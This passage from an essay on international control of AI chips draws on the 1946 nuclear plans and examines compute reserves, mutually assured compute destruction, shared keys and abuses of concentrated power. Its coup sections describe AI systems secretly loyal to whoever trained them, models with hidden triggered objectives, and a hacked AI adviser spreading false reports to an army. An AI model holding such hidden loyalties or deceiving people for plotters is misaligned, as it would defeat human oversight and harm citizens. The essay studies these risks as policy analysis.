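The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, rejected a system in which nations owned nuclear plants and inspectors visited them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Nations could keep only activities that the advisers considered safe. Any nationally owned enrichment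 plant would then be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. If an international agency owned all the AI chips, a private cluster would be just as clear a breach.

The Authority's charter would spread its plants among the leading powers, so that if one power seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs. The advisers also relied on warning, because a government that sent troops into a plant would reveal its plans before it had any bombs.

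President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

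On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

The order of steps was one reason for the failure. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. It also expected countries friendly to the United States to have a majority on the Authority, and without a veto it could not block a vote to punish it. The United States made agreement harder by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been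 unwilling to stop on any terms.

An agency for AI chips would face the same dispute about the order of steps, since China would have to open its sites while the United States still had its large lead in chips. Equalizing the two countries' stocks would mean moving 16.5 million chips from America to China. Those chips would need about 11 gigawatts of power, at the average use implied by Epoch AI's figures for January 2026. No American president is likely to agree to such a transfer. But if members destroyed most of the chips and gave the agency a reserve of 3 million, it could put 1.5 million in each country.

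The agency could also divide the reserve among more hosts. Each would have fewer chips to seize, but more governments might try. The table assumes that each host has a 1 per cent chance of seizing its chips in any year. The middle columns show how long the seized chips would take to complete the project that takes 300,000 chips ten years.

| Hosts | Chips at each | Project time (proportional) | Project time (square root) | Chance of at least one seizure in ten years |
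|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 1 year | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 2 years | 4.5 years | 18% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 5 years | 7.1 years | 40% |
| 10 | 300,000 | 10 years | 10 years | 63% |

If five countries held equal shares of the chips, a government that seized its share would face four times as many chips elsewhere, and the others would have years to respond. Dispersal therefore works fairly well against a single seizure, but badly if the other hosts follow the 1946 logic and seize their own shares, because every host would then have chips for the race that the ban was supposed to prevent. An AI agency would do better to make the seized chips useless than to match the seizure.

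### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

International ownership already exists on a small scale for nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. A country whose reactor fuel is cut off for political reasons, and who cannot buy more on the market, can buy from this reserve if it meets conditions that include IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. The agency's board approved the project in 2010, and donors including the United States, the European Union and the investor Warren Buffett contributed about $150 million. The uranium arrived in late 2019, and no country is known to have needed it.

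Kazakhstan guards the store and could take the uranium, but it would gain very little, because it is already the world's largest uranium producer and has no enrichment plant of its own. The bank's uranium is enriched to just under 5 per cent, far too little for a bomb. A state with centrifuges could enrich it further and make perhaps a hundred bombs, so it makes sense to store it in a country that has no centrifuges.

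Working AI chips are much more tempting because they need no further processing and, at $30,000 each, a reserve of 3 million would be worth $90 billion, 600 times what donors gave the fuel bank. An agency could make its chips less tempting by storing the networking equipment in another country or by keeping only inference chips. It would also have an advantage over the fuel bank, because countries could use its chips over the internet, whereas they have to take delivery of uranium to use it.

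The IAEA also had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and the bank would be of little use if its neighbours could block deliveries. For a store of AI chips, it might be an advantage if outsiders could easily cut off the host country.

### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

The AI Futures Project uses this kind of geography in its scenario AI 2040. In its summary, the group writes that humanity "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". It calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

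The threat of destruction covers chips made after the deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to carry out the threat if the deal breaks down, and governments could use either or both. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. The two sides could also put their new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them "bloodlessly" instead of starting a third world war.

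Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, gives more detail. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If China detected an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's. Each country's chip factories and robots would also be in special zones that the other could easily destroy, because a defector could otherwise rebuild its data centres quickly.

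The plan needs such a drastic threat because it pauses software progress but lets the stock of chips grow. According to Forethought, the stock grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

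AI 2040 would put chips from before the deal into cold storage and apply the threat of destruction only to chips that countries add later. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and both sides carried out their threats, about 99 per cent of the world's computing power would be gone, and who was ahead would depend on the old chips. The plan still needs some other arrangement to keep the owners of those chips from using them.

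Building abroad on this scale would be difficult. Mongolia has roughly 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the American chips of 2026 alone would need about 25 gigawatts. The host governments would also make demands. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as strategically convenient locations, and expects hosts to bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology.

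### Whether the threat would work

Forethought worries most that a government would not carry out its threat to destroy another country's data centres after a breach. If the United States broke the ban, the fear of retaliation that underlies mutual assured destruction would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. China would be certain to lose its data centres, its factories and most of its modern economy, to stop a danger that some of its leaders might doubt.

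Destroying the new chips would also leave China further behind. By the figures Forethought takes from the plan, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. The chips in cold storage would be 80 per cent American and 8 per cent Chinese. China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. On the square-root assumption, American research would go from a third faster than China's to more than three times as fast. China should therefore carry out the threat only if it fears an uncontrolled superintelligence more than an American victory.

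Governments would also have very little time to respond to a violation. A few days of deliberation could be too long in 2033 and certainly would be in 2040. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without human approval. Such systems would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose each side's system checks for violations once a day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time. Over ten years, there would be a 7 per cent chance that at least one system destroyed data centres by mistake. The side it attacked would probably retaliate.

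Withholding the "continue" messages is a safer first response than a strike because the messages can resume if the alarm was false. It would also test the switches. If a data centre kept drawing full power after its messages stopped, the rival would have strong evidence of cheating and a better reason to strike. Governments could therefore stop the chips on weak evidence but demand much stronger evidence before destroying them.

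A defector would try to disable the switches before anyone used them. Forethought points out that the defector could have millions of expert-level AIs search for weaknesses, and proposes guardrails on AI systems worldwide to stop them from being used this way. The defector could also steal the rival's signing key and issue its own "continue" messages. Bombing the data centres would still work in either case, but the defector might already have copied its models and research elsewhere, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild.

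The host could also change sides. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut power to Incirlik air base, where the United States stored an estimated 50 nuclear bombs, and then arrested the base's Turkish commander. The bombs had coded locks, so a hostile government could not easily have used them. American chips in Mongolia might have less protection. China could send troops to seize the data centres instead of destroying them, and it would already control the "continue" messages. The chips would therefore need American messages too, so that neither country could run them alone.

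Hosting becomes harder when more than two powers can build dangerous AI. Forethought expects that if Europe caught up, some European data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then destroy only some of Europe's chips by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might cooperate with Europe instead.

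Either side could also use the threat for ordinary advantage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would make it fairly easy for either country to cripple the other's economy, though its own would be crippled in return. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might end up relatively better off by destroying everyone's. Neither country could protect its own data centres by striking first, however, because destroying those in Mongolia would not stop American missiles from reaching the ones in Canada. That removes one of the usual reasons for a surprise attack, though a government that expected to lose its chips anyway might still rush to use them.

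According to the same critique, the deal has no real decision procedures. A commitment to destroy data centres after a breach requires somebody to decide, possibly within hours, what counts as a breach. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that the group remains very uncertain about the best strategy.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments ban new chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would be much less to destroy if the deal failed. Governments could also add chips later if needed, but they would be very reluctant to get rid of huge data centres they had already built. The main drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the resulting models may be harder to understand.

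### Several keys

Shared control would spread the power to run chips among several parties. With a threshold signature, for example, any three of five governments could sign the permits used in offline licensing, but two could not. The chips could stay in their current data centres, although a host that broke the locks could immediately use all the chips it held.

The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose that each year, each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of losing its key to a thief or joining a plot, and a separate 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to sign.

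| Rule | Chance of an unauthorised permit in a year | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two must sign | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three of five must sign | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of five keys is better on both counts if the keyholders act independently. Governments in the same alliance would not act independently, and a flaw in the shared software could expose all five keys at once.

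The great powers would probably also dislike the larger group because neither could veto the other's permits alone. The United States can stop China's chips under the rule of two by withholding its signature, but under the rule of three of five, China and two other governments could keep those chips running over American objections. Washington and Beijing could require both their signatures plus a third on every permit, but each could then shut down the other's lawful computing at will, as under the rule of two.

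## The power that control of the last legal compute would give

Shared keys and foreign hosts would protect governments from one another, but they would do much less to protect the people those governments rule or countries that hold no key. If a ban destroyed most AI chips and kept a reserve of 3 million, the reserve's custodian would control almost all the computing power that could legally run advanced AI at scale. Chips would be less scarce if they stayed in use under inspection, but every large cluster would still need official permission.

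Control of the last legal AI chips could do harm in four ways. A government might use the chips against its citizens or to stay in office. Insiders might seize them. The companies licensed to run them might become protected monopolies. The United States and China might decide how much computing everyone else gets.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of all three groups. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official obeyed, but the resignations helped to turn Congress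 and the public against Nixon, who left office ten months later. An AI system trained to put the president's orders first would have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three conditions that would make a coup easier. AI systems in the army or the ministries might openly obey one leader rather than the law. They might appear to serve the public while secretly serving whoever trained them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

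All three require AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, when the paper was written. A ban that froze AI near its 2026 level would therefore delay the worst cases, such as an army of robots loyal to one person. Plan A would offer less protection, because it allows AI to become as capable as top human experts.

### A government against its citizens

A government can tighten its hold on a country without robot soldiers. In the path Davidson and colleagues describe, a leader first replaces officials with AI systems that follow his directives, removing the people most likely to refuse an order or leak it. Cheap AI labour then lets the government enforce laws it never had the staff to enforce, and it can enforce them mainly against its opponents. As the government gains control over the press, the courts and the electoral commission, it becomes less likely to lose elections.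 Eventually the leader may be able to dissolve the legislature.

Existing models could do much of the work of surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. If each person speaks and writes 20,000 tokens a day, and one H100 processes 1,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier estimates, about 3,700 chips could process everything that 16 million people said and wrote. Doing the same for 340 million Americans would take about 79,000 chips, under 3 per cent of the reserve.

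The government would still have to record all that speech, and it would need police to act on the results. If the model wrongly flagged one American in a thousand each day, it would produce 340,000 false reports. AI at this level replaces informers and censors but not the police, who can still refuse to make arrests.

A ban would give the government more power because AI would be legal only with its permission. According to Nautilus, chips under the hardwired pause could be set up to run only approved models. A government that wanted to control what people read could refuse to approve any model that answered certain questions. China's 2023 rules already require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Friedman objects that AI 2040 considers mainly who controls the global frontier, and so overlooks how AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state.

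The American government can act quickly against an AI company. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access, apparently because of a way around the model's safeguards. The government later let the model return with extra protections, so the episode is not evidence of political abuse. But a single department had acted, and because its letter was private, nobody outside could judge its reasons at the time.

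Congress might formalize such powers through the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would create an authority to order emergency shutdowns. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, written before a full reading of the bill, enforcement would rest with a single under secretary of commerce, and the states could not step in if that official did nothing. Concentrating authority in one official would also matter if that official overreached.

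### Insiders who take control

The director of a national reserve, or a few senior engineers, could misuse it without moving any chips. They would first need access to an approved model without its safeguards or usage logs, which a director might demand for security reasons. They could then use the model to look for weaknesses in military and government software, or alter the copies of it that everyone else relies on.

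*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario, requiring no robots, in which most officers in an army have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is plausible because coups have often worked by making resistance look pointless. In 1967, sixty soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

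A ban could make such a plot easier by leaving everyone with the same few approved models. Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument against merging all advanced AI development into one national project. If that project's systems had a hidden loyalty or a security flaw, the whole government would share it, and no outside team would have comparable AI to check them with.

Limits on training would not prevent insiders from planting a hidden loyalty. Retraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million words takes about 8×10^19 operations, less than a hundredth of the amount at which the MIRI draft requires approval. In principle, 16 H100s could do it in under an hour and a half, and a cluster that small would not be on the register. The obstacle is knowing how to hide the loyalty well. Researchers have built models whose aims stay hidden until a trigger appears, but Davidson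 and his co-authors judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover.

Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty in a model depends on what they are allowed to see. In one experiment, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. If a manufacturer builds a model's weights into the chips, nobody can plant a loyalty afterwards, but nobody can remove an existing one either.

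### Companies without competitors

A pause could create the monopolists that Eichengreen and colleagues warn of in Mint, because nobody could legally train a rival to an overpriced model. It would also end much of the technical progress that has been cutting the price of running a model about fortyfold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

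Existing open models would limit this power, because anyone with lawful chips could offer them, so scarce chips are the more serious source of monopoly. Suppose customers spend $500 billion a year on AI whatever the price of computing, and a ban cuts the stock from 53 million chips to 3 million. The price of computing would rise nearly eighteenfold, and the owners of the remaining chips would collect all $500 billion. Real customers would give up some uses instead of paying that much, but those owners would still gain enormously if everyone else's chips were destroyed.

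Licence holders would have good reason to lobby to keep the number of licences small. In 1937 New York City capped the number of taxis by requiring each to carry a medallion, which initially cost $10. By 2014 medallions were selling for more than $1 million, and their owners had spent decades resisting any large increase in the number. The medallions lost much of their value only when companies such as Uber found a way around the cap. A ban on AI chips would have to prevent such workarounds.

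AI companies are already helping to shape the rules. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei called for an American law with mandatory audits, independent assessors inside companies and a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model. His company, Anthropic, had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days earlier. His safety argument may be sound, but an established company can afford such requirements more easily than a newcomer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require that no new rule create a regulatory apparatus that could be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this condition by applying its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI.

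### Two powers and everyone else

The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, judging by Epoch AI's sales data, and about a fifth of its people. The draft by Scher and colleagues would turn that lead into legal authority. The two states would be the first members of its Executive Council, and they would fund the technical body and could appoint and dismiss its head. Other governments could join the council's discussions by invitation, but could vote only if it admitted them as members. States that stayed outside the agreement could not own large numbers of AI chips.

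A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model on 16 H100s for a little over a week would need written approval from both an American inspector and a Chinese one. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing therefore gives Brazil little protection, because a refusal from either side is enough to stop the project. Transfers of AI chips need the technical body's approval, and the same two governments can also block those.

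A country might join the agreement to keep its data centres, come to depend on them, and then face slower approvals during a trade dispute. The draft does not authorise such pressure, but the United States has already used access to chips in a similar way. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and required licences for most of them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the United States gained leverage over data centre companies worldwide by restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions. To qualify, cloud providers had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, before most of its requirements took effect.

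Foreign customers had even less say over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could comply with the order only by disabling its most capable models for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. A hospital in Sydney that used them would have lost access because an American department sent a letter to an American company.

The United States and China could also agree to exempt themselves. The draft lets the technical body authorise training above the prohibited level for activities that its head considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless a council member objects. If both countries wanted an exemption, no country without a seat on the council could stop them. Scher and colleagues leave membership of the council open to negotiation and expect states with significant power or leverage over AI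 to seek a place, which would help France or Japan more than Kenya.

### Whether a race would be worse

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a regime that gathers chips in known places, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Astral Codex Ten similarly predicts that an uncontrolled race would end with one company winning, and perhaps taking the share of the world economy that now goes to workers, until its government takes over the company or merges with it.

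The reply holds only if the superintelligence obeys somebody. If it obeys nobody, which the MIRI authors think is more likely, the race ends in extinction instead of dictatorship. Either outcome is a strong reason to prefer a ban to a race, even if the ban carries a real risk of abuse.

This reply does not work against someone who wants to destroy the chips, because that person isn't proposing a race either. Suppose the chance of a lasting tyranny is 30 per cent under a race, 6 per cent if governments keep the chips and 3 per cent if they destroy them. The reply is a reason to prefer 6 per cent to 30. A supporter of keeping the chips still has to show that the chips' benefits justify the extra three percentage points of risk.

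One version of the argument would apply to destruction if destroying the declared chips made a secret project more likely to succeed, because a handful of people might then end up with the only superintelligence. The 3 per cent figure would then be too low, by an amount that would depend on how well inspectors could find hidden chips.

### Destruction by the same measure

Destroying the chips would remove most of the power that the four kinds of custodian could abuse. A director would have no reserve to take over, companies would have no AI computing to sell at monopoly prices, and the US and Chinese governments would have no large data centres to approve or refuse. The two governments might still decide which advanced processors other countries could make, because the line between AI chips and other chips is unclear.

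A government determined to watch its citizens would lose less. Police forces already use cameras, phone records and ordinary computers. Each message can be read separately, so the chips reading them don't need fast links to each other. About 4,900 clusters of 16 H100s could carry out the American surveillance described earlier, and each would be too small to require registration under the MIRI draft. Using them together for one purpose might break the draft's rule against networking small clusters, but inspectors would first have to find them.

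Hidden chips would give a government power at home as well as abroad. A government that secretly kept 79,000 of 53 million chips, or 0.15 per cent, could monitor everything Americans said and wrote, while newspapers, courts and opposition parties had no comparable AI. That amount is near the bottom of the range the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert without being caught.

Destruction also needs lasting enforcement. Astral Codex Ten argues that rules for AI chips need not produce a surveillance state, and compares them with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. The essay also notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. Outlawing chips is more like banning cocaine, while licensing them is more like regulating Xanax. The cocaine comparison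 is imperfect, since nobody can make advanced chips in a jungle laboratory, but a government searching for the last hidden chips would have a reason to enter private buildings.

Some of this surveillance would be necessary even if the declared chips survived. Scher and colleagues want governments to interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the forbidden research, and governments would still search for undeclared clusters. But states that had kept their chips could tolerate missing a small cluster more easily than states that had no chips.

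Better algorithms could eventually extend the search to household devices. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. If efficiency tripled every year, the share would fall to 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after three years. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, which is part of their case for restricting research on algorithms. Destroying the chips would also slow that research, but the people able to do it would still need watching.

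### Safeguards at home and abroad

Governments could make the keeping of chips safer, though no single safeguard covers all four dangers.

| Safeguard | Helps most against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys | An official or insider acting alone | A ruling party that controls every keyholder |
| Limits on permitted use | Partisan use, and private use by executives | Abuse by whoever writes the limits |
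| Public logs | Mass surveillance and favouritism between customers | Small jobs, such as planting a hidden loyalty |
| Rotating inspectors | Slow capture by a company or ministry | A sudden seizure |
| Seats for smaller states | Control by two powers | Abuse inside any country |
| Automatic expiry | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Powers that their holder can renew |

A country could give one key each to a court, a legislative committee and the executive, and require all three keys to run the chips. If each had a one in ten chance of approving an abuse and they decided independently, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. If one party controlled them all, the chance would be close to one in ten. Each key should also authorize only a specific use, because a permit that only switches the chips on lets the custodian run anything.

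Limits on use could require government AI to obey the law and not serve a political party. Davidson and colleagues add that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several independent developers. Buying from several developers would be difficult under a ban that approved only one or two models. The AI Futures Project proposes a stopgap that would require companies to devote all their computing power to outside customers. Executives could not keep a share for themselves, but a government could still be a customer.

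Public logs could record which customer used how many chips, for how long and with which model. Surveillance that occupied 79,000 chips out of 3 million would be hard to leave out of these logs. Using sixteen chips for an hour and a half would be easy to hide among 72 million chip-hours a day, so auditors would have to examine the models too. Recording the content of people's conversations in the logs would itself be surveillance. Plan A instead proposes that consumer AI services keep no such data.

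Inspectors working inside the companies, as AI Frontiers proposes, would be well placed to notice abuse. Replacing them regularly makes corruption less likely to last. If one in ten inspectors would take a bribe, a single inspector who serves for ten years has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt throughout. Ten who serve a year each have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one corrupt inspector, but the next inspector can discover what he ignored. Rotation therefore works better against slow abuses than against a coup carried out in one night. Foreign inspectors also have their own governments' interests in mind, and Friedman points out that they could use their access to spy.

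Smaller states would need votes as well as seats on an AI council. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. An AI council could require a majority in each of two such groups before it refused anyone access. Plan A would also give middle-ranking countries a share of computing power as a condition of joining. It expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as a ban on new open models, and leave out the parts that spread it.

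A leader could also try to remove the safeguards later. Davidson and his co-authors think that contracts between companies and governments would be among the hardest to remove, because neither side can change them alone. The order against Claude Fable 5 gives reason to doubt this, because a government that can take a company's main product offline in a day has a strong bargaining position. Public logs and shared keys may last longer, because courts, legislatures and foreign governments would lose something without them.

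An expiry date does little to limit a power that is easy to renew. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. American law likewise ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. The law governing a reserve of chips could be stricter and require officials to destroy the chips on a fixed date unless a supermajority of the legislature, including members of the opposition, votes to keep them.
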